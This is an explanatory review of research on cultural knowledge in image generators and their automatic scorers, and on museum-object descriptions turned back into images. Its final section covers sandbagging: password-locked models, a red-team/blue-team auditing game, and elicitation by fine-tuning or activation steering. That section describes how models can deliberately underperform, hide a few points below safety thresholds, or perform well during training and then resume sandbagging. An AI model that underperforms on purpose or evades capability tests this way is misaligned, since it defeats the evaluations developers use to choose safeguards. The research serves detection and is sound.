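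Nayak and colleagues also asked about details that the prompt left out but people from the culture would expect, such as the sacred fire at a Hindu wedding. Across four generators, the pictures missed cultural expectations 44% of the time. In 68% of those failures, the picture got something wrong that the prompt explicitly requested, and in 49% it missed something the prompt only implied; some pictures did both. Google's Imagen 3 contributed fewer pictures than the other generators because its filter blocked 29.5% of the prompts, mostly under rules against depicting children.

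### When the scorer has the same gaps

If neither the generator nor the scorer has learned what banku looks like, the scorer may accept a generic dumpling as banku. Rege and colleagues describe a related problem, generative entanglement, in which a scorer overrates a generator because the two learned from overlapping data.

Their example is CLIP, a type of network that measures how well a picture matches a text. One version was trained on LAION-2B, a collection of web pictures also used to train Stable Diffusion. It scored Stable Diffusion 1.5 higher than FLUX.1 [dev], whereas the human raters slightly preferred FLUX. But two scorers trained on other collections also scored Stable Diffusion 1.5 higher, so the shared training data can't fully explain the result. Scorers trained on different web collections may still have many of the same gaps, because the same countries are scarce in all of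 the collections.

A larger model can still have this problem. Rege and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rate the pictures and explain its ratings. It overlooked culturally specific details and sometimes praised a picture for being accurate to the wrong culture. For example, it treated the Korean festival of Chuseok as Chinese. These errors were especially common for countries such as Nigeria, Ghana and Iran.

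Scorers can also reward stereotypes. *Culture in Action* (Malakouti, Gong and Kovashka, 2025) tested pictures of 576 social activities in 16 countries. One activity was "elephant ant man", an Indonesian game like rock-paper-scissors. A CLIP scorer gave a picture containing elephants a higher score than a more accurate one, because the elephants matched the words. Across the study, scores of this type rose as pictures became more exaggerated, while human ratings fell.

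Malakouti and colleagues had language models list what a picture of each activity should contain, including clothing, objects and the positions of people. Another model then described the generated picture, and a program compared the description with the list. The resulting score, which also penalized exaggerated and unexpected content, agreed with people's judgments better than the other automatic methods they tried.

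By this measure, the generators included 4 to 8% more of the expected content for richer countries such as France than for countries such as Nepal. But part of this difference could come from the lists. If the language models wrote less accurate lists for Nepal, a correct picture of Nepal would match its list less well.

### Asking communities what a picture needs

In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) asked people who know a cultural artifact to decide what a good picture of it must show. They held workshops with 27 people: 10 blind or partially sighted people in the UK, 9 people from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and 8 from Kerala. Participants discussed real and generated pictures of six objects and said which ones were acceptable and why. The researchers turned the points participants agreed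 on into lists of yes-or-no criteria. A picture had to meet every criterion to pass.

Johnson and colleagues also had GPT-4o write criteria for the same objects. Its criteria for the Kasavu saree, a white and gold garment from Kerala, were mostly right. For a guide cane, which blind people use to detect obstacles, it required a red band, but participants explained that red tape often means the user is both deaf and blind. For a braille notetaker, it required a visual display, which is useless to a blind person, so an image generator scored against those criteria would lose marks for correctly omitting one.

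The researchers then collected 50 pictures of each object, ten from each of five generators. A researcher who had run the relevant workshops applied the community criteria, and GPT-4o applied the same criteria separately.

| Object | Passed by researcher | Passed by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 12% |
| Mridangam (drum) | 10% | 21% |
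| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% |
| Chundan Vallam (racing boat) | 0% | 17% |

GPT-4o passed too many pictures of five of the six objects, even with good criteria, because it couldn't reliably see some of the features the criteria described. It agreed with the researcher 98% of the time on whether a cane was white, but only 39% of the time on whether the dots formed valid braille and 43% on the shape of the boat's stern.

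People had trouble too. A second researcher, who had not run the workshops, applied the guide cane criteria and agreed with the first on only 64% of the pictures, partly because the wording was unclear. One of them took a requirement for white "sections" to mean at least two, but one was supposed to be enough.

The criteria also cover more than accuracy. Braille notetakers can have an ordinary or a braille keyboard, and the criteria allow both, but participants preferred pictures with a braille keyboard because it better represents their culture. Comparing the pictures with photographs of real devices would not reveal that preference.

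While preparing the workshops, Johnson and colleagues found a clear case of a generator failing to connect a name with its object. The researchers spelled the Indian objects' Tamil or Malayalam names in Roman letters because both languages use their own scripts. Given "A photo of a Chundan Vallam", Stable Diffusion 3 drew food and buildings. DALL-E 3, which automatically rewrites prompts, had turned the same request into a detailed English description of a long, slender snake boat. When the researchers gave Stable Diffusion 3 that kind of description, it drew boats on a river.

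As with banku, the fuller prompt produced the right kind of object, but none of the 50 boats in the later test passed. The prompt may have caused some of these failures. The published example of a rewritten prompt asks for "intricate carvings" on the boat, while the community criteria require a plain wooden bow, so a generator could fail by following the prompt closely.

OpenAI's GPT Image-1, the newest of the five generators, produced 29 of the 44 pictures that passed, out of 60 attempts. FLUX.1 [dev] produced none, even though it received detailed descriptions and GPT Image-1 received only the names.

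### Generators that look things up

The best generators of 2026 can search the web before generating an image. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught*, tested nine generators on SearchGen-Bench, a set of 751 prompts based on requests and failures they found on a commercial image platform. Of these, 651 need specific knowledge, such as the appearance of an alebrije, a brightly coloured folk-art creature from Oaxaca, Mexico. Cultural objects are one of twelve categories, which also include game characters and recent events, so the totals do not measure cultural knowledge alone.

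A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored each picture from 0 to 100 on several scales. Some scales measure knowledge, for example by checking the picture against a list of details it should contain. Others are meant to measure drawing ability, whatever the subject. The table shows one scale of each kind for the 651 prompts that need knowledge.

| Generator | Checklist | Image quality |
|---|---|---|
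| GPT Image 2 | 71.2 | 75.1 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 64.4 | 71.4 |
| Nano Banana | 41.0 | 57.1 |
| Qwen-Image-2 | 28.5 | 42.2 |
| FLUX.2 Klein 9B | 24.2 | 36.8 |

The open generators' overall scores were much lower on the prompts that need knowledge than on the other 100, by up to about 40 points. GPT Image 2's score was only 0.1 points lower. Wang and colleagues conclude that the weaker generators lack knowledge rather than drawing ability, and that the best ones avoid this drop by searching.

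A lack of knowledge may not fully explain the lower scores. The researchers chose the 100 easier prompts because generators already did well on them, so some fall was inevitable. The weaker generators also scored much lower than GPT Image 2 on image quality, which should not depend on knowledge. They may be worse at drawing these subjects, many of which are complicated diagrams, or the scorer may have given lower quality scores to pictures with the wrong content.

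Supplying the missing knowledge is a more direct test. Wang and colleagues had a language model search for pictures and text and pass them to Qwen-Image-2. Searching for everything that might be missing raised the score from 37.2 to 45.3 on prompts that needed a visual reference. It lowered the score from 70.7 to 60.4 on prompts that needed no search, because unnecessary references distorted subjects the generator could already draw. A more selective search raised the score to 49.1 on the first set of prompts, but that method also kept the better of two pictures, one made with the search results and one without. Part of its advantage probably comes from having two chances, since it also gained 5.8 points on the prompts that needed no search.

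The search results therefore supplied some of what Qwen-Image-2 lacked, but its best score was still far below GPT Image 2's. The references may have been poor, or the generator may have been unable to use them. *Gen-Searcher* (2026) reports that even Nano Banana Pro often gets an object's appearance wrong, because it searches for text but not pictures.

Search also makes a test like the one with banku harder to interpret. If a system draws banku correctly from its name alone, the generator may have learned the name, or the system may have looked it up and written a more detailed prompt. An auditor can tell which happened only by turning search off.

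## Museum objects described in words and turned back into images

An image generator may draw the wrong thing because it was given a bad description. *Polytropos* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the generator the same and tested descriptions written by vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and write text. Each model described a museum object, the generator drew the object from the description alone, and another model used the drawing to name the culture the object came from.

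Museums have a practical interest in the result because visitors who can't see an object can't check an AI's description of it. According to the programme of the museum conference MCN (2026), a group of US art museums has spent two years exploring the use of generative AI to describe artworks, because most collections are too large for staff to describe every object for blind and partially sighted visitors.

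### Judging a description by the picture it produces

Researchers had already used round trips from image to words to image to score captions. *A Reconstruction-Based Framework for Caption Evaluation Beyond Reference Captions* (2026) gives the usual rule, which is that the better of two captions is the one that leads to a picture more like the original. For an image *I* and a caption *C*, the score is

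$$S(I, C) = \Phi\big(I,\, G(C)\big)$$

where *G* is a fixed image generator and *Φ* measures how similar two images are. An early test of this kind, *Do DALL-E and Flamingo Understand Each Other?* (2022), found that better reconstructions went with better captions. *A Novel Evaluation Framework for Image2Text Generation* (2024) proposes using such reconstructions to score captions without human-written ones for comparison.

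For *ScaleCap* (2025), 25 volunteers ranked reconstructions of 50 images by their similarity to the originals. In *RICO* (2025), a model compares the original with the reconstruction and uses the differences to improve the caption. *CycleCap* (2026) uses the similarity between the two images as a signal to train the model that writes the descriptions.

A similarity score measures how much information a description lost, but not what kind. Jiang and colleagues distinguish between features an object shares with others from its culture, such as a typical style, and features that make it a particular object, such as its inscriptions, pose or damage. Their main score measures only whether the culture is still recognisable.

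### Separating the describer from the other models

The targets were 374 objects from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York and the Getty in Los Angeles. They included ceramics, metalwork, paintings and sculpture from the Americas, the ancient Mediterranean, East Asia and Europe. Five models each described every object, giving 1,870 descriptions. The researchers added 230 curator-written descriptions of Getty objects.

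OpenAI's image service drew one picture from each description. The recogniser, GPT-4.1-mini, was given only the picture and named a culture, and a DeepSeek language model judged whether the answer matched the museum's record. *Pothen* (Jiang, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on a related benchmark of 750 objects from the same museums, such a judge matched people's decisions about 88% of the time.

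If the recogniser names the wrong culture, the description may have left something out, the generator may have drawn it badly, or the recogniser may have misread a good picture. To estimate the recogniser's own errors, the researchers showed it the original photographs. They used the same generator and instructions for every description, so differences between describers can't come from using different generators. The curators' descriptions provide a human comparison.

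None of these controls measures the generator's errors separately. A generator that draws a certain type of jar badly will do so no matter who describes the jar, and some describers may happen to use wording that suits the generator. Producing several images from each description, with more than one generator, would help show how much of the result depends on the generator.

The five describers are also not the strongest models available. Jiang and colleagues began with fifteen models and kept those whose descriptions passed an automatic check for more than 90% of the 750 objects. The check covered grammar, coherence and completeness, but not accuracy. GPT-5.4, which is newer than any of the five, passed for only 74% of the objects.

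### More matches than the photographs

The recogniser's answer matched the museum's record for 195 of the 374 photographs, or 52.14%. The match rate for the reconstructions was between 54.55% and 59.09%, depending on the describer. The table compares the results for each object before and after reconstruction.

| Describer | Kept (both matched) | Lost (only the photograph matched) | Gained (only the reconstruction matched) | Neither matched | Reconstructions matched |
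|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 170 | 25 | 51 | 128 | 59.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 166 | 29 | 50 | 129 | 57.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 169 | 26 | 40 | 139 | 55.88% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 160 | 35 | 45 | 134 | 54.81% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 169 | 26 | 35 | 144 | 54.55% |

The photographs' score counts the kept and lost objects, and the reconstructions' score counts the kept and gained ones, so the change in score is

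$$\frac{\text{gained} - \text{lost}}{374}$$

With LLaVA's descriptions, for example, the recogniser gained 45 objects and lost 35. Its score rose by 10 objects, or 2.7 percentage points, but the outcome changed for 80. Across the five describers, 16% to 21% of objects changed outcome.

Some of these changes may be due to chance or to the wording of the recogniser's prompt. With a different prompt requesting five facts about each object, including its culture, GPT-4.1-mini matched 216 of the same 374 photographs (57.75%). At least 21 photographs therefore changed outcome with no description or drawing involved. The new score would put the photographs ahead of three of the five sets of reconstructions and level with a fourth. The reconstructions might also have scored higher with that prompt, but they were not tested with it.

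Even with the original prompt, the increase is clearly larger than sampling error for only two describers, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. GPT-4.1-mini may have had an advantage because it was also the recogniser, and it may have mentioned the features it uses to identify a culture. Jiang and colleagues chose it as the recogniser because it was the most accurate of the four candidates that returned complete answers for all 374 photographs. Qwen3-VL-Flash matched 231 photographs, 15 more than GPT-4.1-mini, but its answers for five objects were unusable.

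### Looking for the particular object

The researchers also asked GPT-4.1-mini whether it recognised each picture as a specific museum object. It answered yes for 2.67% of the photographs but only 0.49% of the reconstructions. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the descriptions preserve which culture an object comes from but not which specific object it is.

This test is too insensitive to support much of that conclusion. GPT-4.1-mini labelled only 10 of the 374 photographs as known, and the researchers could confirm three of those. Even perfect copies would have scored no higher than the photographs themselves. The test therefore mainly measures whether GPT-4.1-mini has memorised an object, and it had memorised very few. A more sensitive test would show it a reconstruction beside photographs of several similar objects and ask which one the reconstruction came from.

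The descriptions provide more direct evidence. According to the account supplied with one set of Chinese wall panels, they are made of natural stone whose patterns resemble landscapes. A model described them as paintings "executed in ink on stone" in the tradition of China's scholar-painters. In another description, a figure in a Chinese wall painting faces the viewer, but people who studied the picture thought the figure was facing away. Both descriptions fit the culture but appear to get the object wrong. They come from seven case studies, which can't show how common such errors are.

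In a small pilot study, the researchers compared each description with the original photograph and the reconstructed image, which helps show where an error began. One description wrongly gave a pair of wall lights a classical mask and symmetrical arms, but the real lights have animal heads and asymmetrical branches. A portrait on a reconstructed jar faced the wrong way because the description didn't give a direction. Another reconstruction had lids on vases that have none in the photograph, and the researchers treat the lids as a possible addition by the generator.

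Details may also be missing because of the prompt, which instructed the describers to put cultural significance ahead of visual form and not to describe everything they could see. It required at least one feature specific to the object, but a model could leave out a figure's pose and still follow the prompt. The test measures what a museum-style description preserves, and the same models might preserve much more if asked to write for someone who had to redraw the object.

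### How a stereotype can raise the score

One of the objects in *Pothen* is a celery vase made by the United States Pottery Company between 1849 and 1858. GPT-4.1-mini misidentified it as Dutch from the photograph. If a description identified it as an American vase and the generator added an eagle and some stars, the recogniser would probably answer "American". The score would rise even though the picture showed a different vase.

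Jiang and colleagues explain their results in a similar way. They think a describer that has learned more about an object's type than about the object itself fills the gaps with typical features. But the generator could add the same features when working from an accurate but incomplete description. To test for stereotyping more directly, researchers could check whether reconstructions of different Japanese prints resemble one another more than the original prints do.

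Another, simpler explanation for some of the gains is that the describers were sometimes told an object's culture. The catalogue information they received with the photographs included the culture for 328 of the 750 objects in the original collection. These were probably the Met's objects, since exactly 328 came from the Met. A describer could copy the word "Japanese" from the catalogue, and the generator could then draw something Japanese.

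The results are consistent with this. For the 144 Met objects in the test, the reconstructions matched the museum's record 7.2 percentage points more often than the photographs did, averaged over the five describers. For the 230 Getty objects, the difference was only 2.4 points. However, the two groups also differ in origin, with all the Met objects coming from the Americas or East Asia and most of the Getty objects from Europe or the ancient Mediterranean. Repeating the test without the catalogue information would show how much that information contributed.

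The generator might also have recognised a famous object from its description and drawn it from memory. To check, the researchers asked gpt-6.1-sol, the language model used with the image service, whether it recognised the object in each description. They kept only the 300 objects for which it clearly answered no to all five models' descriptions. On these, the reconstructions still scored between 56.0% and 60.3%, compared with 54.0% for the photographs, so memorisation of this kind probably doesn't explain the increase.

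If other models learn from these descriptions, they could repeat the errors. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) examines loops in which models repeatedly generate and describe images. Successive images were generally very similar from the second round onward, so much of the change in those loops happened early. The images were not of museum objects, though, and Jiang and colleagues ran only one round.

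### American objects that look European

The recogniser did far better with some regions than others. The table averages the reconstructions over the five describers.

| Region | Photographs matched | Reconstructions matched | Neither matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Asia | 80.0% | 86.4% | 12.0% |
| Ancient Mediterranean | 56.0% | 61.2% | 30.6% |
| Europe | 54.5% | 52.7% | 32.7% |
| Americas | 25.0% | 32.8% | 62.8% |

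The gap between East Asia and the Americas was 55.0 points for the photographs and 53.6 for the reconstructions, a change well within sampling error. The gap was therefore already present in the photographs, and the descriptions did little to close it.

Museums record 99 of the 100 objects from the Americas as American, but many were made in European styles. In one example, two descriptions correctly called an object American, yet the recogniser classified one of the reconstructions as European Rococo. The generator had no obvious way to show in a picture that the object was American, and the recogniser might have misclassified even an exact copy. Low scores for American objects are therefore weak evidence that the describers know little about American art. The earlier tests were stronger evidence that the generators lacked knowledge, because they drew the wrong kind of thing when given a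 cultural object's name.

### Comparison with curators

The recogniser matched 122 of the 230 Getty objects to their culture from photographs, and 120 from images reconstructed from the curators' descriptions. It lost 27 objects that it had matched from the photographs and gained 25 that it had not. With the models' descriptions, it lost 21 to 27 and gained 25 to 35. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models' descriptions lose about as many cultures as the curators' do but gain more, and so move objects further towards what is typical of their culture.

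The evidence that the models gained more than the curators comes almost entirely from GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which gained 35 and 33 objects. The other three models gained 25, 26 and 26, almost the same as the curators.

The curators' descriptions seemed to identify particular objects more often. When gpt-6.1-sol read the descriptions, it claimed to recognise a specific object in 75 of the curators' 230, compared with 18 to 30 of each model's. The difference was much smaller among the claims the researchers could confirm, which numbered 22 for the curators and 10 to 17 for each model. The Getty also publishes its curators' texts, so gpt-6.1-sol may have recognised the wording rather than the object.

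Curators' descriptions are a useful comparison, but they don't show the best result a description could achieve. Curators write to document and interpret objects, often for people who can see them, so they may not mention a shape or colour that is obvious in the photograph. Descriptions written by people for someone drawing the objects would be a stricter comparison.

### Refused and excluded objects

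The image service refused to draw 49 of the models' 1,870 descriptions on safety grounds. Jiang and colleagues counted each refusal as a failure to match, even though the image generator's filter caused it, not the model that wrote the description. If the recogniser had matched the photograph, they counted the object as "lost", as though the description had left out its culture. A refusal audit, by contrast, studies the blocked requests themselves.

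The rule affects the comparison with curators most, because 42 of the 49 refusals involved the Getty objects. Up to 42 of the five models' 117 combined losses on those objects could be refusals. Without the refusals, the models might have lost noticeably fewer cultures than the curators.

The final results show no refusals for the curators' descriptions because of how the researchers chose the objects. For most of the selection, they tried the curator's description first when an object had one. If the image service refused it, they dropped the object without trying the models' descriptions. They excluded 33 objects this way and four others after different patterns of refusal.

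The researchers removed objects whose catalogue entries contained words associated with nudity or violence, although they kept historical East Asian weapons and armour. In the pilot study, the image service blocked 3 of 12 Getty descriptions, including one of *Saturn Devouring One of His Children*. The results therefore provide little evidence about nudes and violent scenes, which are common in European and ancient Mediterranean art.

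## Finding hidden ability by training on correct answers

Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, is harder to detect than an image service's refusal to draw an object, because the wrong answers look like ordinary mistakes. This difficulty matters most in tests for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, because developers use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs.

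Auditors can look for hidden ability by briefly training a model to reproduce a target, in this case one correct worked answer, and then testing it on new questions. Almost any model can learn to reproduce one answer, so the auditors measure how much the model improves on the new questions. A large improvement suggests that the model already had the ability, because one example can hardly teach a complicated skill. To check that assumption, researchers need models whose hidden ability they already know.

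### Models that need a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built models of this kind in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained a capable language model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password shows what the model can do, while an unsuspecting auditor would record only the score without it. Researchers can then judge any elicitation method by how much of the gap between the two scores it closes without the password.

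*Password-locked models*, a forum post about work at the research organisation Redwood Research, gives two reasons for studying such models: to learn how well tests work on a model that isn't trying, and to learn how well an organisation could hide what its models can do.

Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that doesn't supply the ability itself. For translating single French words, telling the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but attaching a French–English dictionary is not. Like the dictionary, training on thousands of examples would supply the ability.

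The researchers locked models on four main tasks: writing code, solving maths problems, explaining faults in code, and answering multiple-choice exam questions. When the task required a long answer, one demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, but the multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. This may be because a full solution shows much more about how to answer well than a single letter, which is also easy to memorise.

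The demonstrations also had to be good. When the researchers trained locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but worse than they did with the password. An auditor who trains on mediocre answers could therefore see a clear improvement and still underestimate the model.

Auditors who can recognise good answers but can't write them can use reinforcement learning to reward the model for correct attempts. This recovered most of the hidden ability on the two code tasks. It worked poorly on maths because the locked model was imitating a model that was very bad at maths, so the locked model rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

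*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared elicitation methods on password-locked models and on a version with a more robust lock. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) report in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* that it found prompting and training both brought out hidden ability, while steering the model's activations did not, and that only training worked for writing code.

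### An auditing game

In those experiments, the researchers knew which models were locked. In December 2025, Taylor and colleagues, from the research organisation FAR.AI, the AI company Anthropic and AISI, reported a harder test, in which auditors had to work out which models were sandbagging and which were honest.

A red team of three or four people prepared five models and chose five tests. A blue team of the same size had to decide which models were sandbagging, and on which tests. The blue team could compare each model with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model it knew to be honest.

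Both sandbagging models were password-locked. The red team gave two of the three honest models odd behaviors to make them look suspicious. The third, Yew, was a copy of the small reference model with 300 extra layers that did nothing, so it was as slow as a large model but no more capable than a small one. The table shows how likely the blue team thought each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | Phase one | Phase two |
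|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagged on most of the tests | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on computer security puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, but padded to look large | 95% | 95% |

In phase one, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It judged one of the five correctly, fewer than the two or three expected from tossing a coin. The red team had trained one model, Cedar, to imitate a weaker model, and the blue team did not detect this when it reviewed Cedar's transcripts.

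Trying different prompts was misleading, because honest models often improved as much as sandbagging ones, sometimes with prompts that had nothing to do with the task. The blue team also used probes, simple programs trained to find signs of dishonesty in a model's internal activations. The probes correctly flagged Cedar, but they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

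Even the blue team's one correct judgement, on Oak, was partly luck. The team gave its highest estimate of the chance of sandbagging, 92%, for BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems on which Oak was not sandbagging. Its estimate for the security puzzles, where Oak was sandbagging, was 75%.

In phase two, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. For a given test, it picked a question that Claude Opus 4 reliably solved and the suspect model reliably failed, then trained the suspect on Claude's worked answer. Cedar improved so much that the blue team now correctly identified it. The team also narrowly cleared Maple but wrongly cleared Oak, which left it with two correct out of five.

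The blue team ran out of time before it could train Oak on the security puzzles or train Yew at all, so the second score partly reflects the time limit rather than the method. The percentages are probably more extreme than the team's real beliefs, because to win, the team had to give every sandbagging model at least 90% and every honest one at most 50%.

In an earlier trial game with simpler models, the blue team caught one of two sandbagging models and accused none of the three honest ones. None of those honest models had odd habits, so the false accusations in the final game were probably due largely to the red team's deliberate distractions. A game with such distractions is a fair test of auditing a dishonest developer, but it may be too hard a test of finding sandbagging that arose by accident.

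### What one demonstration changed

After the game, Taylor and colleagues ran most of the training the blue team hadn't had time for. The table shows accuracy before and after training on one worked answer from the same test. Intercode CTF is the set of security puzzles, and GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

| Model | Test | Before | After one demonstration | With the password |
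|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar (sandbagging) | BIG-Bench Hard | 75% | 92% | 90% |
| Cedar (sandbagging) | Intercode CTF | 31% | 59% | 58% |
| Cedar (sandbagging) | GPQA Diamond | 37% | 54% | 45% |
| Cedar (sandbagging) | Tic-tac-toe | 59% | 100% | 96% |
| Oak (sandbagging) | Intercode CTF | 28% | 64% | 41% |
| Baobab (honest) | GPQA Diamond | 55% | 65% | (none) |
| Baobab (honest) | Tic-tac-toe | 28% | 98% | (none) |
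| Maple (honest) | Tic-tac-toe | 5% | 59% | (none) |
| Yew (honest) | GPQA Diamond | 26% | 35% | (none) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (honest) | BIG-Bench Hard | 61% | 71% | (none) |

In every case of sandbagging, one demonstration raised the model's score above its score with the password. To compare results across models, researchers use the share of the gap recovered, which is the accuracy gained divided by the gap between honest and sandbagged accuracy:

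$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{a_{\text{after}} - a_{\text{sandbagged}}}{a_{\text{honest}} - a_{\text{sandbagged}}}$$

For a locked model, the honest accuracy is usually the score with the password. On Intercode CTF, Cedar gained 28 points (from 31% to 59%). The gap between its starting score and its honest accuracy was 27 points (from 31% to 58%), so it recovered 28/27 of the gap, or about 104%.

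The same calculation for Oak gives 36/13, or 277%, but a demonstration can't restore almost three times what a model was hiding. Oak's password probably didn't bring out everything the model could do, since Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which the red team modified to make Oak, scored 56% on these puzzles before any changes. The demonstration probably also helped Oak in ways unrelated to the lock, because similar training raised the unaltered Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which had no lock, from 57% to 63% in a separate comparison.

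That 63% is arguably a fairer figure for honest accuracy, because it includes the ordinary benefit of seeing a demonstration. With it, Oak's share becomes 36/35, or 103%, and Cedar's becomes 28/32, or 88%. Cedar's shortfall is 4 points on a test of 78 puzzles, so it could easily be chance. Either way, one worked answer removed all or nearly all of the sandbagging. An auditor examining a real suspect has no password or unaltered copy for comparison, so auditors can use the share to test methods on models with known abilities, but not to measure what a real suspect is hiding.

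The post-training figures are probably slightly too high, because the researchers tested each model at several stages of training and kept the best result. On a 200-question test with accuracy near 50%, chance alone would make the best of five independent results about 4 points higher than a single result. The actual inflation should be smaller, since the model answers the same questions each time. It may explain part of the honest models' smaller gains, but not a jump of 28 or 36 points.

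### Why removing sandbagging is easier than detecting it

To remove sandbagging, auditors only need to make sure that the recorded score is no lower than what the model can do. They can train every model on a worked answer and use the higher of its scores before and after training, without knowing why the score rose. If a model that wasn't sandbagging gains 10 points, the higher score is still the right one to use, because the first score underestimated its ability too.

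To detect sandbagging, auditors have to decide how large a gain is suspicious. Except in tic-tac-toe, the sandbagged scores in the table rose by 17 to 36 points, while no honest model gained more than 10 on any test. A cut-off of 15 points would have classified all of these cases correctly, but it is easy to pick only after learning which models were sandbagging, and there are very few cases.

A model that hides less of its ability would also be harder to detect. On BigCodeBench, a programming test, Cedar scored 4 points higher with its password than without it. One demonstration raised its score by 9 points, compared with 8 points for the honest Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A developer who wanted to keep a model just below a safety threshold might need to hide only a few points.

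No cut-off works when tic-tac-toe is included, because Baobab gained 70 points and Maple 54, both more than Cedar's 41. The opponent always gave the same replies to the same moves, so a model could win every game by repeating the moves in the demonstration. Such a gain comes from copying, so the test questions must differ enough from the worked answer to prevent it.

Honest models can also improve because a worked answer shows them the expected format or how to use a tool correctly. In phase one, the blue team put an example of a successful tic-tac-toe game in Maple's prompt, and Maple's score rose from 5% to 48%, partly because it made fewer mistakes with the game's tools. The team took this as strong evidence of sandbagging.

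False alarms matter even more when sandbagging is rare. Suppose 2 out of 100 models are sandbagging, and a test flags both of them but also flags 10% of the other 98. It would flag about 12 models, and only 2 of those (17%) would be sandbagging. In the game, two of the five models were sandbagging, which is probably a much higher proportion than auditors would meet in practice.

The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* argues that detection is still worth pursuing because a model that sandbags may also be deceptive in other ways, which raising its score doesn't address. It also notes that outside testers sometimes can't use this method because they don't have permission to train the models they test.

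### Demonstrations from a different task

Auditors may have worked answers for some tasks but not for the one that concerns them. This wasn't a serious obstacle with Cedar, because one worked answer from GPQA Diamond raised its score on the security puzzles by 17 points and its tic-tac-toe score by 41.

This method didn't work with Oak. Training Oak on a BIG-Bench Hard problem raised its score on that test by 7 points but had no effect on the security puzzles. During the game, the blue team had tried two such demonstrations, seen no improvement on the puzzles, and wrongly concluded that Oak was honest.

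The earlier experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues fit this pattern. Training on one locked subject often unlocked others, even when each had a different password. Training on a type of problem not used in the locking was not very effective. If a model holds back on only one subject, auditors may need a worked answer from that subject.

Improvement on a second task also does not prove that a model was sandbagging. The non-sandbagging Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained about 10 points on BIG-Bench Hard from a programming demonstration, as much as from a BIG-Bench Hard demonstration.

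The blue team also tried training the models to comply with harmful requests, in case this removed sandbagging along with refusals. Refusals fell almost to zero, but no model's test scores improved, and most fell. In these models, sandbagging was separate from the refusal to produce a script or a picture, so an auditor who has removed a model's refusals can't assume it is doing its best.

### Changing internal values instead

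Le and colleagues recovered hidden ability without training on answers. They compared a model's internal values when it answered honestly and when it sandbagged, then set a few of them to their honest levels. Across eleven password-locked models, this recovered between 94% and 101% of the performance gap on multiple-choice questions and matched the results of training.

They also suggest why steering failed in *The Elicitation Game*. In one model they examined closely, accuracy stayed low as they gradually moved the values towards the honest level, then jumped once the values passed a threshold, so a small push in the right direction would have seemed to have no effect.

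The method's main weakness is that it needs examples of the model answering honestly, which researchers usually got from these models by using the password. An auditor who could already get honest answers would have much less need for the method. However, Le and colleagues found that honest answers on one subject can help unlock another, which makes the method more useful. An adjustment based on school science questions also brought out hidden knowledge of hazardous subjects.

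However, an adjustment that worked on models trained to sandbag did not work on models instructed to do so. The method also recovered only 44% of the gap in one of three password-locked models released with *The Elicitation Game*, and failed on models with the stronger lock.

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, told four models either to answer correctly or to underperform. They looked for attention heads (components that pass information between words) whose connections to related heads weakened most when the models were told to underperform. Turning these heads off recovered some of the lost performance, and lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 points when the models were told to answer correctly.

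A detection test needs a change that raises the scores of sandbagging models but not honest ones. However, Niyigaba and colleagues chose the heads by comparing honest and sandbagging answers from the same model, so they too started with information that an auditor might not have.

### Models that might resist

In all these experiments, researchers had trained or instructed the models to sandbag. A password lock can be a very simple rule, and training may remove a simple rule more easily than a habit that developed along with the rest of the model's abilities.

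Greenblatt and colleagues tested part of this concern with small models that applied sequences of simple functions to numbers. Some models had the lock from the start of training, while others acquired it later. Those locked from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, but the total was still small. This is mildly reassuring, although these models were far simpler than any that auditors would worry about.

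A model that chose to sandbag might also recognise that it was in training, perform well until training ended, and then resume sandbagging. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) reports that models could do this when they could distinguish training from deployment. If the training rewards the model's own attempts, however, those attempts would reveal the ability, so auditors should keep them as well as the final test results.

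A model that reasons about sandbagging might be easier to catch than Cedar or Oak in one respect. Taylor and colleagues point out that it may have to work out when and how to underperform, and that this reasoning could appear in its written notes. Their own models had learned to underperform directly, without needing to plan it.

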